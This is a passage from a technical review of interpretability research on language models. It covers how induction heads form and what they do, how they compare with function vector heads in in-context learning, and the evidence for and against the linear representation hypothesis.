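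Published checkpoints of other models are usually too far apart for a better test. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction heads had reached their final size by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 20 billion in OLMoE and 23 billion in OLMo 1B. These are upper limits, since the heads may have formed long before the checkpoint where the study detected them. A proper test would fix the predicted number of updates before training a new model with a different optimiser schedule and longer contexts.

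### Repeated word pairs

The formula has no term for the content of the training text, although induction heads are useful only if pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues first varied the proportion of text chunks that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they began to form.

They then distinguished frequency from reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same chunk. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

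The researchers generated artificial text from the pair statistics of web pages, set the two quantities to chosen values and trained 60 models. Induction heads failed to form when either value was too low, and reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 they formed. With the values exchanged they did not, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs. According to a curve fitted to the results, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of one half when

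reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

At a frequency of 0.1, this requires a reliability of about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.9, about 0.16 is enough.

This boundary does not carry over to natural text. The researchers measured a frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of only 0.07 in web text cut into chunks of 64 tokens. These values are far below the boundary, yet models trained on such chunks formed induction heads. This is probably because all tokens in the artificial text were equally likely to repeat reliably, whereas in real text names and technical terms repeat reliably much more often than other words. The average reliability would then understate how reliable the pairs the model learns from are.

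In a third experiment, with fully synthetic data, repetition alone did not produce heads with high prefix-matching scores. Even with both quantities at 0.9, no head scored highly unless the process that generated the text also made each token depend on the one before it. In some cases without this dependence, other measures showed partial induction behaviour, which Aoyama and colleagues could not explain. Near the boundary, induction heads also formed more readily when tokens fell into categories and when a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language.

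These experiments narrow the general claim. Two attention layers make the circuit possible, but a model trained on text without reliable repetition is not expected to form it, so the circuit's absence there is not a counterexample.

### Why the change is abrupt

The onset may be sudden because the model's output depends on a product of several quantities that all start small. Suppose the output is a·b·c, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate (1 − abc)·bc. If all three start at 0.01, bc is 0.0001 and a hardly changes. The same holds for b and c, so the loss stays on a plateau until the three have grown enough to speed up one another's growth. If b and c are already 1, the rate for a is 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

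In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a vector version of this model to guide an experiment on a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a third image of the same class as one of the two. The transformer first learned to guess between the two labels, stayed at 50 percent accuracy for a while, and then abruptly learned to choose the correct one.

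The researchers repeated the training while "clamping" parts of the circuit, that is, supplying the correct output of those parts from the start. When they gave the previous-token head a perfect attention pattern, the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. When they clamped the whole first layer, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss curve became smooth, or nearly so, only when they left a single part to learn. They identified three parts that behave like a, b and c: passing on the previous token, matching the query with the key, and copying the label to the output.

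This account also explains some differences in timing. Adding character classes delayed matching but not copying, while adding labels delayed copying but not matching. Either change postponed the sudden drop. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could similarly delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

Their ablations also revealed a hydra effect, in which the weaker heads together made up for the loss of the strongest induction head. Removing the strongest head reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, although it could reach 98 percent on its own.

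Competition from simpler strategies can lengthen the plateau too. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers had to infer from each sequence how likely each symbol was to follow another. They first gave every symbol equal probability, then based their predictions on how often each had occurred, and then switched rapidly to counting pairs of adjacent symbols. The experiments gave evidence that the simpler strategies delayed the final one.

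### Deriving the formation time

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the formation time mathematically for a simplified transformer. Its input consists of N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and it has to output the matching label. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, just three of these mattered:

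- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

At first, the untrained attention returns an average over the whole context, and the correct label's share of that average is of order 1/N. Passing on this average is better than outputting zero, so γ grows first, in a time proportional to N. The first layer also averages, so each label's position contains a small amount of information about its own item. This gives β a gradient of order 1/N², so β takes a time proportional to N² to grow. Once β and γ have grown, α has a large gradient and grows quickly. The total time is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long.

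The proof also assumes that only α, β and γ can change, that all input vectors are orthogonal, and that the question always concerns the last pair. Training is continuous and uses the entire data distribution, so there is no batch size. The model has no MLPs, and each layer writes its output to separate coordinates instead of adding it to a shared stream. Simulations agreed with the quadratic law, but they tested the derivation only in this simplified setting, not in a language model.

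Under other assumptions, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) derives a different rate. For a transformer that does not learn to predict every token in turn, the time induction heads take to form is proportional to N/log N, where N is the context length. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would make formation take about 1.8 times as long. The theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and a particular way of encoding positions, and it does not capture some effects of more sophisticated optimisers.

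In both derivations, induction heads form more slowly with longer contexts, while in the regression by Aoyama and colleagues they form in fewer updates. The results are compatible if context length has several effects. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, each sequence contains one question, so additional pairs only add distractions. In ordinary text, a longer chunk also supplies more predictions to learn from and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits dominate at first and then level off, after which the difficulty of finding the right token matters more. That would account for the late formation they saw at long contexts, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results. To test it, one could lengthen the context while holding constant the number of tokens per update and the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs. If the explanation is right,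 induction heads should then take more updates to form, even at context sizes where the regression formula predicts fewer.

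## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do more than copy repeated names and may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers.

This claim relies on a looser version of the circuit, because literal copying could not support it. A head that performs fuzzy induction matches the current token to a similar earlier one and promotes something that resembles the token after it. In their model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test for induction heads and also performed fuzzy induction. When the same sentences appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier language whose translation would come next. Another head was tested on lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number for its type (here,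 a month and an animal). It attended mainly to "April fish", which is of the same type, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. About 65 percent of its attention went to the right places.

These are selected examples, and the researchers treated them as showing only that the claim is plausible. They graded their evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
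| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives a rival explanation. Large models have more heads, so other combinations of heads in different layers could form in the same window of training and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The paper describes its case as stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, because a model could reorganise itself while its in-context learning score stays constant.

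### Falling loss and learning from examples

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this debate. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean that a model's loss is lower on later tokens in a text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token the token-loss difference. They reserve "in-context learning" for the more common meaning, few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

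A mechanism can be important for one kind of in-context learning and useless for another. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". A literal induction head at the last colon finds the earlier colons and promotes the words that followed them, "Athens" and "Beijing", which are both wrong. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, because the answer is not in the prompt. In extractive tasks, the model only has to find the answer in the prompt.

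The token-loss difference can also miss few-shot learning. Five pairs of countries and capitals take up only about 20 tokens, so a model has learned the task well before the 50th token. And if removing some heads raises the loss by 0.2 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference stays the same even though the model's predictions have got worse.

### Function vector heads

Two groups of researchers had found another candidate mechanism for few-shot learning. They extracted a vector representing a task, such as naming a country's capital, from certain attention heads. When they added this function vector to the model's activations, the model performed the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads that carry such vectors, called function vector (FV) heads, with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

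They scored induction heads in the usual way, by their attention on repeated random tokens. To compute a head's FV score for a task, they

1. averaged the head's output over many prompts, each with ten correct examples of the task,
2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and
3. replaced the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer.

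The FV score of head a is f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y], where p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā is the head's average output, and f(·)[y] is the model's score for the correct answer y.

The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector (FV) score were mostly different heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by FV score. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes heads that carry function vectors. Earlier studies, including one on a model with 66 billion parameters, found that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but they did not control for this overlap.

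Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function vector (FV) heads by sparing the top 2 percent of FV heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2 percent of induction heads when they ablated FV heads. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The gap widened with size, and above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still did a lot. When in-context learning was measured by token-loss difference instead, neither kind mattered more than random heads in the smallest models. Above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than FV heads, though the difference shrank as the models grew.

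The comparison somewhat favors FV heads. The FV score selects heads by their causal effect on few-shot answers, which is very close to what the ablation tests, while the induction score selects heads by where they attend in meaningless text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, so a head could not qualify merely by helping with one test task, but this did not remove the advantage. The more informative result is that ablating induction heads without high FV scores had no more effect than ablating random heads, since their definition did not guarantee this.

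Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models built on a 3-billion-parameter design. They also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at each position in the text. Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised it by a roughly constant amount, which largely cancels out in the token-loss difference. The damage from removing induction heads grew with position, so it did affect the difference. In the ordinary model, removing FV heads still did more damage, even for late tokens. One ablation can therefore change the token-loss difference more than another while raising the loss less.

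The other two models reused layers. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of them during training, and the other applied the same block twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for late tokens. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four layers. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how engineers build and train it.

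### From one kind of head to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no heads that made the opposite change.

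Yin and Steinhardt considered two explanations for the fall in induction scores. Induction may be an early, simple mechanism that the model gradually replaces with a better one. Or the heads may combine induction with something else, so that their scores fall only because they divide their attention among several functions. Yin and Steinhardt preferred the first explanation because removing FV heads with low induction scores also did serious damage, which is hard to explain if induction is an essential part of the FV mechanism. However, some FV heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to start with induction. Testing whether the model as a whole needs to requires intervening in training.

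### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues did this with a training method called HAPAX. It leaves a token out of the training loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair earlier in the text. If "Quill Marsh" appears twice, the model still receives the second "Marsh" as input but isn't trained to predict it. The method excluded 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model this way and an ordinary one with the same settings.

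The HAPAX model was much worse at copying, with a final accuracy on repeated random tokens 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 93.7 percent and the HAPAX model 13.3 percent. A control model with equally many tokens excluded at random scored 93.5 percent, so the drop was not merely due to counting fewer tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent in a sudden burst. The HAPAX model showed no such phase change. Only one of its heads reached that score, and it took 1,800 steps to emerge.

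The HAPAX model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, it averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model 20.6 percent. The ordinary model's lead came from three tasks about whole sentences, on which it averaged 39.2 percent and the HAPAX model 9.4 percent. On the other 31 tasks, the HAPAX model averaged about 20.4 percent and the ordinary model about 18.8 percent. When a task has few possible answers, the right one often appears among the examples and a model can copy it, so the task is not purely abstractive. When the researchers chose examples whose answers differed from the required one, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. In this test, both models also began to improve at about the same time in training.

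The safer conclusion is that the two models are roughly equal at abstractive tasks, not that the HAPAX model is better, because the two versions of the test are biased in opposite directions. At every position that still counts towards the HAPAX model's loss, the correct token is one that has not followed the current token before. Training therefore removes the reward for copying and also teaches the model to avoid whatever token an induction head would predict. Six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the score of the token they attended to. Avoiding these tokens helps in the example with the capitals, where it rules out "Athens" and "Beijing", but hurts when the answer appears among the examples.

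This is evidence against the idea that abstractive learning has to wait for the phase change. FV heads also formed in the HAPAX model and remained important for these tasks, so they do not need many strong induction heads to form first. They may still need some, since one strong induction head and some copying ability survived. The accuracies are low in absolute terms, and the main comparison rests on one run of each model, although two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

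HAPAX also helps clarify what the token-loss difference measures. This measure improved suddenly in the ordinary model, as usual, but got worse over training in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues restricted it to tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model vanished, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore probably mostly an improvement in copying. Copying still helps predict ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's loss on all tokens was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the control.

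### More practice at copying

The opposite intervention is to train a model on extra repetition. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short snippets to the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. At first a snippet preceded half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Other models received snippets with the copy reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and all models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

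In the two smaller sizes, the snippets brought induction activity forward to earlier layers but hardly changed scores on standard few-shot benchmarks (23.9 against 23.6 percent with 0.5 billion parameters, for instance). The scores should have risen if stronger induction heads meant better few-shot learning. At the largest size, a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text was clearly better on 19 simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. This is a weaker test of the question, because the snippets did not strengthen induction heads at that size. The natural-text model had 12 selected heads with a positive induction score, and the snippet-trained model had six.

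Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. In the billion-parameter models, this lowered performance on the 19 tasks by 19.5 percent for the model trained on natural text and by 14.5 percent for the one trained with repeated snippets. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0 and 2.6 percent, respectively. They concluded that a circuit can be present without being "load-bearing", that is, without the model depending on it. The distinction is useful, but these ablations are noisy. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads improved performance by 17 percent. Sabry and Belz also did not exclude FV heads from removal, so their 19.5 percent drop does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who also found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones before they controlled for the overlap between induction and FV heads.

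### Several phases instead of one

Learning to infer tasks may also involve more than one abrupt change. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a two-layer transformer on three artificial tasks, each with its own way of assigning labels to the same 64 classes of items. The model saw four items with their labels and had to label a fifth from a class not among them, so it had to work out which task applied rather than copy a label.

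Accuracy rose in three steps, with a different circuit at each. At first the model used only the item in question and guessed the task, which gave 30 to 40 percent accuracy. Then it also attended to the labels in the context, ignoring which items they belonged to, and reached about 75 percent. Finally it paired each item with its label, used the pairs to identify the task, and reached 100 percent.

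The second step works by elimination. Suppose there are two tasks and eight classes. Each task gives every class its own label, and the two tasks never give a class the same label. The item has two candidate labels, one from each task. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. With four examples, this happens in four cases out of seven. The model has to guess in the other three, so its accuracy is 4/7 + ½ · 3/7, or about 79 percent.

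The final circuit starts like the induction circuit, with a first-layer head that combines each label with the item before it, but its second half does not copy. With several heads per layer, the accuracy curve became smooth even though the circuits still changed abruptly, so a large model could go through such phases without a visible bump in its loss. This toy model shows that task inference can develop in stages, but it doesn't establish that this happens in language models.

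### What is left of the broad claim

The weaker part of the claim, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning in larger models, now has causal support. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Other components also matter, even in copying tasks. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in a 70-million-parameter model, removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head did more damage than removing the head.

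The more ambitious half of the claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, is probably false if in-context learning means few-shot learning, and unproven if it means falling loss. Induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than FV heads do, but none of these experiments established how much of that difference induction heads produce. Olsson and colleagues had asked why, if large models worked differently from small ones, none of their measurements showed any sign of it. The later work suggests this is because the token-loss difference depends little on the mechanism that becomes more important with size.

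Defenders can fairly reply that the original claim was about falling loss, and that the original paper described its evidence for large models as correlational. Few-shot accuracy also begins to rise when induction heads form, long before FV heads appear, and many FV heads start out as induction heads. The defenders' best argument is that fuzzy induction heads, which match by meaning, may be the same heads that score highly as FV heads. If so, Yin and Steinhardt left intact the heads that the claim was about. Similarly, HAPAX mainly suppressed literal copying. A stricter version also excluded tokens that resembled an earlier continuation, which removed 52.5 percent of the training tokens, and the model still learned abstractive tasks. But that version compared only the tokens' embeddings, and fuzzy induction may match more abstract properties that arise in later layers.

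The way researchers identify FV heads weakens this reply. They replace a head's output with its average over many prompts with different examples, and the average still helps the model answer. The average cannot contain an answer retrieved from the current prompt, so it must carry information about the task in general. A head might both retrieve similar examples and signal the task. But if every head that uses earlier examples counts as a fuzzy induction head, the claim is almost impossible to disprove. To keep it testable, its defenders would have to show that FV heads stop working when they cannot attend to the matching earlier examples.

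## Versions of the linear representation hypothesis and the evidence for them

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. It generalises from cases such as function vectors, which work by being added to a model's activations.

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that arithmetic with word vectors could solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if there were a fixed male-to-female direction. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the smallest angle to the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, answered 75 percent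 of such questions correctly, but less than 30 percent on BATS, a larger and broader collection of analogies published in 2016. Many relations between words apparently had no common direction, though some did.

### All features or only some

The 2022 paper on toy models made the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" popular. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The usual wording does not specify how many features the hypothesis covers, so in 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished a weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all features this way.

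The weak version has a lot of support. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, political perspective and truthfulness, among others. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge.

Such examples are weak evidence for the strong version, because researchers who search with linear tools will mostly find linear representations. Some of a network's knowledge may also have no explicit representation. For instance, a chess program could always move its knights correctly because of many small dispositions in its weights, with no internal variable for the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. If much of a network's knowledge is tacit, even a complete list of its directions would leave out part of what it computes.

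The strong version also does not imply that every direction has a simple meaning. A network could use a direction to count the steps of an internal procedure. This representation would be linear, but nobody could interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

### The causal version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form for a model's last layer. Let λ(x) be the final vector that the model computes from a text x, and γ(y) the vector for the word y in the unembedding matrix. The probability of y as the next word is then proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A concept is anything that can change in isolation, such as the gender of the person a word refers to. Pairs like "king" and "queen" differ only in that concept. Park and colleagues distinguish three things that "linear" can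 mean here:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words all point the same way, so γ(queen) − γ(king) is a positive multiple of γ(woman) − γ(man).
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from λ(x).
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to λ(x) changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They proved that the subspace property implies the measurement property. In the ratio of two probabilities, the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

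log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If every pair's difference is a multiple of one direction g, λ(x)·g predicts the choice within every pair. The equation follows from the model's architecture and holds for any two words, even unrelated ones such as "queen" and "teapot". The empirical claim is that the differences for many pairs share a direction.

The intervention property requires a vector v with v·g > 0 and v·g′ = 0 for the direction g′ of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding cv to λ(x) then raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to c, without changing the log-odds of "King" over "king".

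The vectors v and g generally differ, because angles in this space are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all probabilities unchanged. Suppose the directions for gender and language are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The matrix that turns (a, b) into (a − b, b) maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, although the model's predictions stay the same. Training depends only on the predictions, so nothing guarantees that the original angles are meaningful. This freedom is greater than the freedom to rotate the residual stream, since rotations preserve angles.

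Park and colleagues therefore chose a measure of angle under which independent concepts are at right angles. Their causal inner product is

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ·Cov(γ)⁻¹·g′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. In effect, it rescales the space until the word vectors vary equally in all directions. The steering vector v is then simply Cov(γ)⁻¹g, so one can calculate it from word pairs without collecting any example texts. The formula assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Even then, it contains as many free numbers as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues set them all to one for lack of a principle for choosing them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

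### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS, in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well that pair lined up with it. The pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts.

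This does not contradict GloVe's poor score on BATS, because BATS is a stricter test. A word pair can point in roughly the right direction, much more closely than random pairs do, even when the arithmetic lands nearer to a wrong word than to the right one.

The directions also worked for probing and steering. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the male-to-female direction did not. The model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding a little of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely, and adding more removed "king" from the top five.

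Park and colleagues also reported that most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. This is weaker evidence, because meaningless directions would have been nearly at right angles too. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine of the angle between two random directions is about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, had clearly larger values, which is more informative.

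The causal version covers only some features. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that it needs concepts with two values that pairs of single tokens can express. Truthfulness, for example, is not such a concept. One pair can also fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and represents categories as polytopes (many-cornered solids) whose corners are the members. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi object to the polytopes for the same reason they object to the right angles.

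### Features that add and scale

So far, a direction has meant a single line. Chris Olah, who led the early work on circuits, argued in 2024 that the essential properties of a linear representation are instead addition and scaling. When several features are present, their vectors add up, and when a feature is more intense, its vector gets longer without turning.

Neither property requires a feature to have only one dimension. Suppose a network represents hue in a plane, with red, green and blue pointing in different directions. A more intense red has a longer vector in the red direction, and the vector for hue still adds to the vectors for shape and size. The whole activation is then

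x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace. If every list has only one entry, each Vᵢ is a single direction and the familiar picture returns.

### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, a feature for latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and a feature for dog breeds into parts that are never active together. A circular feature can't be split in either way, because each coordinate restricts the possible values of the other.

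They looked for such features by grouping the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. They found few other interpretable cases and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

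Next they tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. In an early layer, the researchers moved the point for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. This shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 failed at both tasks even though it has the circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

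*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 with a general mechanism for ordinary addition and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle in steps of one twelfth. This is compatible with the earlier study, because moving a point on the circle makes the model start from a different month, which changes the answer however the model does the sum. The intervention therefore shows that the circle carries the identity of the month, but not that the arithmetic takes place on it.

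Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the point for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing a weekday halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

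They also moved the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, so the circle behaved like seven separate states. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the point mostly stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre, rather than settling between the two days. When the odds were even, it moved towards the centre by 21 to 27 percent.

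This last result fits the idea that intensity scales a direction, with confidence as the intensity. It also means one could describe the weekdays as seven one-dimensional features that happen to lie in a plane. Engels and colleagues would still count the circle as irreducible under their purely statistical definition. But whether the two-dimensional description is better depends on whether later layers use the order of the days. For the months of the year, work by Feucht and colleagues suggests that the addition itself does not use the order.

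### Magnitude in place of direction

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give a different kind of counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a single internal vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them, so its vector had to hold the whole sequence.

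If the strong version is right, each position in the sequence should have its own subspace. To test this, the researchers searched for the best set of subspaces, copied some of them from one sequence's vector into another's, and checked whether the network then produced the correct mixture of the two sequences. They also tried giving each pair of adjacent tokens its own subspace.

Neither worked in the smallest networks, so they looked for another code. They noticed that these networks let in less of each successive token. A network can then use the same direction for a token at every position and mark the position by the vector's length. Similarly, the number 372 stores three digits in one quantity, and changing the middle digit from 7 to 5 means subtracting 2 × 10. The middle digit has no direction of its own, because all three digits lie on the same line. In the network, replacing token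 A with token B at position j should mean adding sⱼ(e_B − e_A), where e_A and e_B are the two tokens' vectors and sⱼ is the scale for that position.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each kind of intervention had exactly the intended effect, by the number of dimensions of the network's internal vector:

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
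| A subspace for each token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each adjacent pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only interventions based on scale worked. The method of searching for subspaces was probably not at fault, because it succeeded in other networks of the same size that were trained to copy without feeding their own output back in. In the largest networks, interventions based on subspaces and on scale both worked, so a successful intervention does not always identify a single description of the code.

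### What the counterexamples refute

The GRUs show that the strong version is not true of all neural networks. Their token vectors still add up, but a vector's length indicates position rather than intensity, so a feature such as "the third token is b" has no direction or subspace of its own. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because these were tiny networks with an artificial task, and larger ones had linear subspaces. A transformer also keeps a separate vector for every position in the text, so there is less need to compress a sequence into one vector.

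The circles refute only the requirement that each feature has a single dimension, and only if the weekdays count as one feature rather than seven. Engels and colleagues themselves describe the circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

The same applies to spirals. According to Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent numbers on a spiral when adding two-digit numbers. A simple spiral places the number a at (a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10)). The first coordinate grows with the number, and the other two repeat every ten, so 3, 13 and 23 share an angle. This curve fits in three dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat circles and other curves as examples of representation manifolds, which Gupta and colleagues describe as geometric structures in activation space that reflect the structure of the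 feature.

Representing numbers along a curve instead of a straight line can let a neuron pick out a single number. If the numbers from 1 to 9 lie on a straight line, a neuron that takes one dot product and applies a threshold can detect "more than 5" but not "exactly 5". If they lie on an arc in two dimensions, the neuron's weight vector can point towards 5, with a threshold set so that only 5 activates the neuron.

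If features can have several dimensions, circles and spirals no longer contradict the strong version, but the claim is also weaker. A feature with as many dimensions as the activation space could have any shape, so the claim is informative only if the subspaces are small and someone specifies how small.

### Why networks might use directions

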